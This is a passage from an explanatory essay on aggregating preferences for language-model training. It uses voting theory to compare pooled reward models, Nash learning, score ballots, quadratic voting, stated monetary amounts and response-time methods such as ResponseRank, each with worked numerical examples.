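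Hundreds of annotators will rarely be unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers train on comparisons made under each principle. A response could then be more helpful and less harmful than another and still get a lower score.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply distortion, the worst-case welfare ratio used to evaluate voting rules, to methods for training language models. They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users choose according to a Bradley-Terry model with the same slope, β. They analyze one prompt at a time, and their main results assume an unlimited number of comparisons.

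If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

To see why, take a slope of 4. Suppose 2 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the other 98 per cent value the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The first group almost always picks the special response, while the second picks against it only slightly more than half the time. Every comparison therefore splits about 50–50, so no method can identify the special response. Yet its average utility is about 0.020, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

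Reinforcement learning on a pooled reward model chooses the Borda winner if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model. This method's distortion is at most the square of the formula above. When β is large, the distortion grows at least in proportion to β, about twice as fast as the best possible guarantee.

| Slope, β | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled reward |
|---|---|---|
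| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

These limits don't depend on the number of responses. By contrast, the Borda count has unlimited distortion when voters make no errors, as the growth in the table's last column suggests. The improvement depends on users sharing the same slope. A group of unusually consistent users would have more influence than their utilities justify.

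Restricting drift can make a pooled reward much worse. Suppose β is 10, and nearly all comparisons involving response a or b are against a third response, c. Of every 5,000 users, 4,999 value c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, and one values b at 1 and the others at 0. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of the one user who prefers it. The reward model therefore scores b above a, although a's average utility is 500 times as high.

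This would do no harm if the language model could freely produce c. But if the starting model almost never produces c and the drift limit prevents a large change, training moves the model towards b, so the distortion of reinforcement learning on a pooled reward can grow exponentially with β. Direct preference optimisation does equally badly in this framework.

The construction needs comparisons between responses that are very different from those the language model is likely to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when developers compare responses drawn from the starting model. They also note that their results apply to public chatbot rankings based on a single Bradley-Terry fit, where the top-ranked model may be much less useful to the average user than another.

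### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Some methods don't use scores. Nash learning from human feedback, for example, trains a language model to produce responses that do well head-to-head against those of any other permitted model. It treats training as a game between two language models, in which the goal of each is to produce the response that annotators are more likely to prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can improve its win rate by changing only its own behaviour.

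For a single prompt with no limit on drift, the solution is what voting theorists call a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that wins or ties on average against every other distribution. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. In the example with groups of 60 and 40 annotators, it always chooses A, while a pooled reward favours B.

In Foley and Maskin's example of a Condorcet cycle, x beats y by 32 votes, y beats z by 38, and z beats x by 30, so each response loses to another. The maximal lottery chooses x with probability 0.38, y with 0.30 and z with 0.32, and each response ties against it. A reward model has to break the cycle, and does so by giving y the highest score. It predicts that y will narrowly beat x, although x wins 66 per cent of their comparisons. In practice, developers approximate Nash learning's solution by training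 a model against responses from versions of itself, usually with a penalty for drift.

Nash learning achieves Gölz and colleagues' best possible guarantee for every slope, even with a limit on drift. The proof takes three steps:

1. At the solution, the language model wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every permitted model, including the one with the highest average utility.
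2. Each user's chance of picking a response changes by at most β/4 for each unit of utility. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it changes by an average of at least (σ(β) − ½) per unit.
3. If the best model's average utility were more than (β/4) / (σ(β) − ½) times that of the Nash model, these limits would force the Nash model to win less than half the time. This ratio equals the formula for the best possible guarantee.

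The method doesn't need a shared slope or any other assumption about intensity, though this guarantee does. No alternative would win a majority of comparisons against a maximal lottery, so one can defend it much as one would a Condorcet winner.

Suppose every annotator ranks response X second, and three rival responses each get a third of the first choices and tie with one another. If each annotator values her favourite at 1, X at m and the other two at about 0, X has the highest average utility when m is above one third.

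| Method, with no limit on drift | No errors, any m | Slope 4, m = 0.1 | Slope 4, m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | X scores 0.69 above each rival | X scores 0.37 below each rival | X scores 1.28 above each rival |
| Majority vote on each pair, then a reward | X first | X last | X first |
| Nash learning | Always X | Never X | Always X |
| Highest average utility | X only if m is above one third | The rivals | X |

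Without errors, all three methods choose X even if everyone thinks it is nearly worthless. With a shared slope of 4, all three get the extreme cases right but still choose X when m is between about 0.25 and 0.33, where each rival has a higher average.

The harm to minorities with strong preferences is clearest when there are only two responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American federal aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users each lose 0.1 if the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20 per cent each gain 1. Mentioning them raises average utility by 0.12. But if users make no errors, leaving the grants out wins 80 per cent of comparisons, so Nash learning with no limit on drift produces a chatbot that never mentions them. A pooled reward leads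 to the same result.

With a shared slope of 4, mentioning the grants wins only 52 per cent of comparisons, because the well-off majority often picks the answer that omits them. With a slope of 10 it wins 42 per cent, and both methods again leave the grants out. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving extreme preferences full weight is also risky, since the people with the strongest preferences may want something harmful.

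## Asking for intensity directly

Rankings and choices are at best indirect evidence of how strongly people feel, so one could ask them directly. A voter could score each candidate, mark the largest gaps in her ranking or pay for extra votes, and an annotator could put a price on the difference between two responses. All these methods need some way to compare one person's answers with another's and to deal with people who exaggerate to get the result they want.

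### Score ballots

On a score ballot, each voter gives every candidate a number, say from 0 to 100, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In the earlier example, Ann would give Left 100, Centre 90 and Right 0, and Ben would give them 100, 10 and 0, so their scores would differ even though their rankings are identical.

Cara's honest scores would match Ben's, even though the election matters ten times as much to her. A score ballot makes voters comparable by giving them all the same range, as if they all had the same amount at stake. Voters who don't use the whole range lose influence. Someone who scores the candidates 60, 50 and 40 has a fifth of Ben's influence on the contest between Left and Right, whether or not she cares less about it.

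Voters can often gain by exaggerating. Suppose the 90 voters who rank Centre second in the 100-voter example honestly give it 50 points, and the ten Centre voters give their second choice 1 point. Centre wins with 5,500 points to Left's 4,506 and Right's 4,504. If Left's supporters lower Centre to 0, Centre falls to 3,250 and Left wins. Right's supporters can prevent this by raising Centre to 100, which brings it back to 5,500. Half of the 90 ballots then give Centre 0 and the other half give it 100, although all 90 voters would honestly give it 50.

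A voter who expects a close race between two candidates generally has the most influence if she gives the one she prefers 100 and the other 0, even if her preference is slight. If everyone votes this way, score ballots contain little more information than approval ballots would. Clelland's estimate for Alaska under STAR voting assumed that voters would not do this.

### Weighted head-to-head counts

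Green-Armytage's *Cardinal-weighted pairwise comparison* gives scores a smaller role. Voters both rank the candidates and rate them from 0 to 100. The rankings decide who wins each head-to-head contest, and the ratings decide how strong each victory is. The strength of X's victory over Y is the sum of the differences between the ratings of X and Y given by each voter who ranks X above Y. These strengths matter only if there is a Condorcet cycle. With three candidates, the method breaks the cycle by ignoring the weakest victory.

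In one of his examples, two similar left-wing candidates, Left A and Left B, run against Right.

| Contest | Votes | Strength in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Right beats Left B | 52–48 | 4,740 |
| Left A beats Right | 51–49 | 4,640 |
| Left B beats Left A | 53–47 | 620 |

A method that measures victories by votes would ignore Left A's 51–49 win over Right and elect Right. The ratings show that most voters hardly care which of the two left-wing candidates wins, so the weighted count ignores the contest between them and elects Left A. Left A would also have beaten Right if Left B had not run.

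The 100-voter example has no cycle, so Centre wins even if the 90 voters who rank it second rate it at 10. When there is a Condorcet winner, the method does not help an intense minority that loses to a mild majority. Green-Armytage says he does not aim to compare utility between people. He gives everyone the same rating range so that voters have equal power to set priorities among their own preferences.

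His main concern is burying, a tactic in which voters insincerely rank a strong rival low. Suppose 46 voters rank the candidates A, B, C and 44 rank them B, A, C, all rating their second choice at 10. Another five rank them C, A, B and five rank them C, B, A, all rating their second choice at 50. A is the Condorcet winner. If B's 44 supporters move A to last place, C beats A 54–46, which creates a cycle. A's 51–49 victory over B is now the narrowest, so a method that counts only votes elects B.

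The ratings prevent this. In a three-candidate cycle, each ballot that uses the whole scale adds 100 points to the three victories combined. With 100 voters, the victories total 10,000 points, so the weakest has at most 3,333. A's victory over B has 4,390 points, all from voters who prefer A, so B's supporters cannot reduce it or make it the weakest. By changing how they rate C, they can only keep A as the winner or elect C, whom they like least.

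Burying can still work when voters see less difference between A and B. In another example, ten insincere ballots make B win because A's victory over B has only 2,040 points. The 23 voters who rank the candidates C, A, B can make A win again by raising their rating of A from 40 to 100. They don't have to change their rankings, but their ratings are no longer sincere.

Green-Armytage argues that burying will be hardest for the voters with the most to gain from it. If B's supporters care a great deal about beating A, A's supporters probably care just as much about beating B, which makes A's victory over B strong. He assumes this symmetry, but it fails in the lopsided cases Dahl described.

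### Marking the large gaps

Voters may find it easier to say where the big differences are than to choose numbers. Cook and Kress (1985), in *Ordinal Ranking with Intensity of Preference*, imagine a ten-member committee assigning candidates to jobs. Six members think candidate 1 is slightly better than candidate 2, and four think candidate 2 is much better. Their ordinary rankings would be the same if the six had the strong preference and the four had the mild one. Cook and Kress think the two cases should produce different results, so they let members express some degree of intensity.

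Kahng and colleagues study a ranked ballot on which a voter can mark the gap between two consecutive options as large or leave it unmarked. A vegetarian choosing between four restaurants might rank them b, d, c, a and mark the gap between d and c, because only b and d serve good vegetarian food. If a voter marks the gap between X and Y, then Y is worth at most α times as much to her as X, where α is between 0 and 1.

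With α = ½ in the 100-voter example, the 90 voters who rank Centre second would mark the gap above Centre if they valued it at 0.1, but not if they valued it at 0.9. The marks would distinguish these two cases if everyone with a large gap marked it. If marking is optional, an unmarked ballot could come from a voter with either value.

The marks also depend on where the zero is. Ben's utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0, so Centre's utility is a tenth of Left's. Adding 1 to each gives 2, 1.1 and 1. These represent the same preferences between lotteries, but Centre's utility is now more than half of Left's, so the mark disappears. Kahng and colleagues assume that utilities are never negative and that each voter's utilities add up to 1. This fixes the zero and gives all voters equal weight, so Ben and Cara again count the same.

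If marks are optional, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for ordinary rankings, because voters may leave every gap unmarked. But ignoring the marks that voters do make can lead to a worse choice. Suppose 1,000 voters, in ten equal groups, choose among 100 candidates. Each group has a different favourite, and voters rotate the order of the other candidates so that none stands out.

1. Without marks, any rule must give at least one of the ten favourites no more than a 10 per cent chance of winning.
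2. Suppose the 100 voters in that favourite's group value it at 1 and everyone else at 0, while the other 900 voters value all 100 candidates at 0.01. The favourite's total is 109 and every other candidate's is 9.
3. The rule's average result is then at most 19, less than a fifth of the best.
4. If the first group had marked every gap, with α at ½, their favourite would have to be worth at least ½ to each of them. Electing it would guarantee about a third of the best possible total, whatever the other voters' utilities were.

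Kahng and colleagues call the loss from ignoring marks the "price of ignorance". With k candidates and a fixed α below 1, it grows like √k for randomized rules and at least in proportion to k for deterministic ones. Even if voters must mark every large gap, the best possible distortion for randomized rules still grows like √k. For deterministic rules, the best known guarantee is still of order k². The proofs don't rule out lowering it to about k^(5/4) with a suitable α, but nobody has found a rule that does so.

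*Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues) applies the ballot to the model in which voters rank candidates by distance. A mark now means that the nearer candidate is at most α times as far from the voter as the next one. As before, distance provides both a zero point and a unit that is the same for everyone.

If marking is optional, no rule without randomness can guarantee a distortion below 3, the same limit as for ordinary rankings. If voters must mark every large gap, the guarantee can improve. When α is 0.6 and every voter's first mark comes no later than the gap between her third and fourth choices, the method of Abbaszadeh and colleagues guarantees a distortion of at most 2.6. If the marks can be anywhere, no such rule can guarantee less than about 2.4 with ten candidates, whichever α the designer chooses.

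Ignoring the marks can again lead to a much worse choice. If α is ½, a voter who marks all five gaps between her first and sixth choices must be at least 32 times as close to her favourite as to her sixth choice. In an example with two voters and ten candidates, this makes her favourite's total distance at most about 6 per cent above the lowest possible. A rule that uses only the rankings cannot identify this voter, and may pick a candidate with three times the lowest total.

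None of these guarantees accounts for voters who exaggerate, a problem Kahng and colleagues leave to future work. A Left supporter who values Centre at 0.9 could mark the gap above Centre to make it look worth at most half as much as Left. Officials could require voters to mark every large gap and no small ones, but they couldn't enforce this because only the voter knows which gaps are large.

### Quadratic voting

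Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration by charging for it. In the original version, people buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v² dollars. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and ten cost $100.

Suppose the result is worth s dollars to someone and each vote she buys raises her chance of getting it by a small amount q. If v votes cost v² dollars, her expected net gain is qsv − v². This is largest when v = qs/2, so she buys votes in proportion to her stake. If she bought twice as many, she would pay four times as much and her expected net gain would be zero. With a fixed price per vote, people would not buy in proportion to their stakes, because anyone for whom one vote was worth the price would want to buy as many as she could.

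In the earlier example of Dahl's problem, 51 people each gain 0.1 from a proposal and 49 each lose 1. If q is the same for everyone, the votes for and against are in the ratio 5.1 to 49, and the proposal fails.

This method measures intensity in money, so a rich person, to whom a dollar matters less, will buy more votes than a poor person who cares equally about a proposal. One remedy is to give everyone an equal budget of credits that they can spend only on votes. With 100 credits and two proposals, someone who cares three times as much about the first would buy about 9.5 votes on it and 3.2 on the second. But equal budgets treat everyone as having the same total amount at stake, so Cara could not show that every proposal matters ten times as much to her as to Ben. With only one proposal, everyone spends all their credits on it, and the result is the same as under majority rule.

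Groups can also buy votes more cheaply by cooperating. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten people can buy one vote each for a total of ten credits. Someone who pays friends to vote her way, or registers under several names, can therefore have much more influence than her stake justifies. People may also disagree about q, so one person may buy more votes than another only because she expects a closer result.

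### Grades and prices for chatbot responses

Developers of language models have long asked annotators for grades of preference, such as the eight-point scale mentioned earlier. When Meta trained Llama 2 in 2023, its annotators could call a response significantly, moderately, slightly or negligibly better, and Meta trained the reward model to produce larger gaps between the two responses' scores for stronger grades. Meta stopped training for larger gaps with Llama 3 because doing so helped less as the amount of data grew.

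Another problem with grades, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, is that a score of 5 on a five-point scale doesn't mean five times as good as a score of 1. They asked labellers for amounts of money instead, because $5 is worth five times as much as $1 if the value of an extra dollar stays constant. Each labeller picked the better of two responses and stated the most she would pay to get it instead of the other.

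Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, gave the more than 25,000 answers mentioned earlier. The response pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic dataset. The labellers reported that stating an amount made each item take about 6 to 10 per cent longer. In one pair where the stated amount was large, the question was about data structures and the worse response was just a spreadsheet error message. In a pair where it was small, both responses explained the term "nuclear family", and the preferred one was more formal and informative.

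Whitfill and Slocum changed direct preference optimisation to use the amounts, so that the language model learns to match the size of each gap as well as its direction, and they tested this method.

In the experiment closest to their theory, labellers compared two imaginary language models that differed on only three prompts. They judged the responses separately and also said which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts matched the overall preference in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices alone. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where training on amounts was right 44 times and training on choices 16 times. These add up to more than 48 because both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent, which implies 12 ties. In the other 36 cases, training on amounts was right 32 times.

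This is the best evidence in the study that stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts, because the overall judgement came from a separate question. But the same person gave both answers, so the test shows that each person's judgements are consistent with each other, not that the amounts are comparable between people. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after seeing promising results, so the difference may be somewhat inflated.

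The advantage was larger in a simulation that took its true values from an existing reward model. Training a language model on the gaps between those values produced a 50 per cent higher average reward than training one only on which option had the higher value. The model trained on gaps did better after 2,000 steps than the other did after more than 14,000. But the simulated labellers reported every gap exactly, which real people can't do.

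They then used the real amounts to train Mistral-7B, a small language model. The first five rows of the table show how often each method ranked two responses in the same order as the labeller.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equally weighted | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
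| Pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts did not make the language model noticeably better at predicting which response people prefer. It did better on the pairs that mattered more to the labellers and worse on style, as one would expect if it gave up small improvements for large ones. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by more than half, but this was only about two extra wins in every 100.

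The figures are also unstable, and most are close to the 50 per cent that guessing would get. With a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, the model trained on amounts got 65 per cent of pairs right and the one trained on choices got 50 per cent. With a stronger penalty, both got 34 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum report no statistical tests for these comparisons.

### What the stated amounts measure

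The earlier finding that training on amounts reduced prediction error by 56 per cent should be read with caution, because both methods were tested on predicting amounts and only one had trained on them. The finding does show that the amounts were not just noise, since training on random numbers would not have helped predict the amounts for new pairs. But a labeller's amounts could be predictable without being a good measure of how much she cares.

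The payments were hypothetical, so a labeller could name a high price without having to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that hypothetical and real payments are not very different. They also paid labellers bonuses for agreeing with each other, which gave labellers a reason to be careful but also to guess the usual answer. On a small set of shared items, labellers agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

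Some answers were in dollars, while others were relative to a reference improvement with a value of 1. To put the labellers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's values by their standard deviation. This removes the effects of differences in wealth and of inflating every answer by the same factor. But it doesn't stop a labeller from inflating only the answers she wants to influence, and it removes real differences in intensity between labellers. If Ben and Cara were labellers, Cara's amounts would be ten times Ben's before the division and equal to his afterwards.

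Dividing this way makes more sense for their purpose, learning one developer's preferences, than it would in an election, because they need a common scale but don't have to give each labeller's welfare its proper weight. A developer who wanted to serve the labellers themselves would have to justify treating their stakes as equal.

### Learning strength from indirect signals

Annotators may also reveal how strong a preference is without stating it. For example, people tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. But some people are generally faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares times only within groups where differences in time should reflect differences in strength, such as comparisons by one annotator.

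It works as follows:

1. Within each group, sort the comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest.
2. For each comparison, calculate the reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of 0 at the end of the list.
4. Train the reward model to make the observed order likely, using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. In this model, the chance that a comparison with gap s comes next is eˢ divided by the sum of the same quantity for all those still left.

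Suppose an annotator makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the reward model gives them reward gaps of 1.7 and 0.5, the observed order has a probability of 0.42. If the gaps are swapped, the probability is 0.17, so training favours the larger gap for the faster choice. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the same in both cases. With only one comparison in a group, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley-Terry.

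The method uses only the order of the response times, so it doesn't assume that a choice made twice as fast is twice as strong. The order of the gaps in utility can still reveal a lot about their sizes. If the gap from A to B is neither larger nor smaller than the gap from B to C, B is halfway between A and C. With enough options, such comparisons determine one person's utilities up to a choice of zero and unit. ResponseRank doesn't compare one annotator's speed with another's, and it fits a single set of scores to everyone, so it can't show that one annotator cares more than another overall.

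Kaufmann and colleagues first tested it in the simulations described earlier. Each dataset had 50 comparisons, and the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. The table gives the correlation between true and predicted gap sizes, averaged over 100 runs.

| Simulated choices | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
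| Bradley-Terry noise | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Gathering evidence until a threshold | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Mixing the annotators together made it worse than ignoring response times, so the method depends heavily on using only comparable times. These simulations assumed that stronger preferences produce faster choices.

Real response times were much less useful. MultiPref is a dataset of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers, with four annotations for every pair of responses. For each annotation, it records how long the annotator took and whether they called their preference slight or clear. Kaufmann and colleagues used it to compare three signals, and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate set of comparisons.

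- Response times performed poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to fill in categories and written reasons while the clock was running.
- Stated strength improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
- Agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3 points, and matched Bradley-Terry's final accuracy with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.

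Agreement may have worked best for reasons that have little to do with intensity. Like a majority's margin, it reflects how many people share a preference, so it may have helped mainly by giving more weight to reliable labels. Results on RewardBench 2 can't show whether this is the reason, because the benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks the better response first, not whether the gap between the scores is the right size.

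The ResponseRank paper also tests its method on simulated robots and a driving task, using differences in the tasks' true rewards as the signal. The reward models were generally more accurate and the resulting behaviour somewhat better, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest hesitation as another signal. Developers might also look at how much of a response a user rewrites, or ask another AI system to rate the importance of each difference, as Claude did in Whitfill and Slocum's evaluation. An annotator has no reason to distort her response times unless she knows that developers are using them, in which case she could make a preference look strong by clicking quickly.
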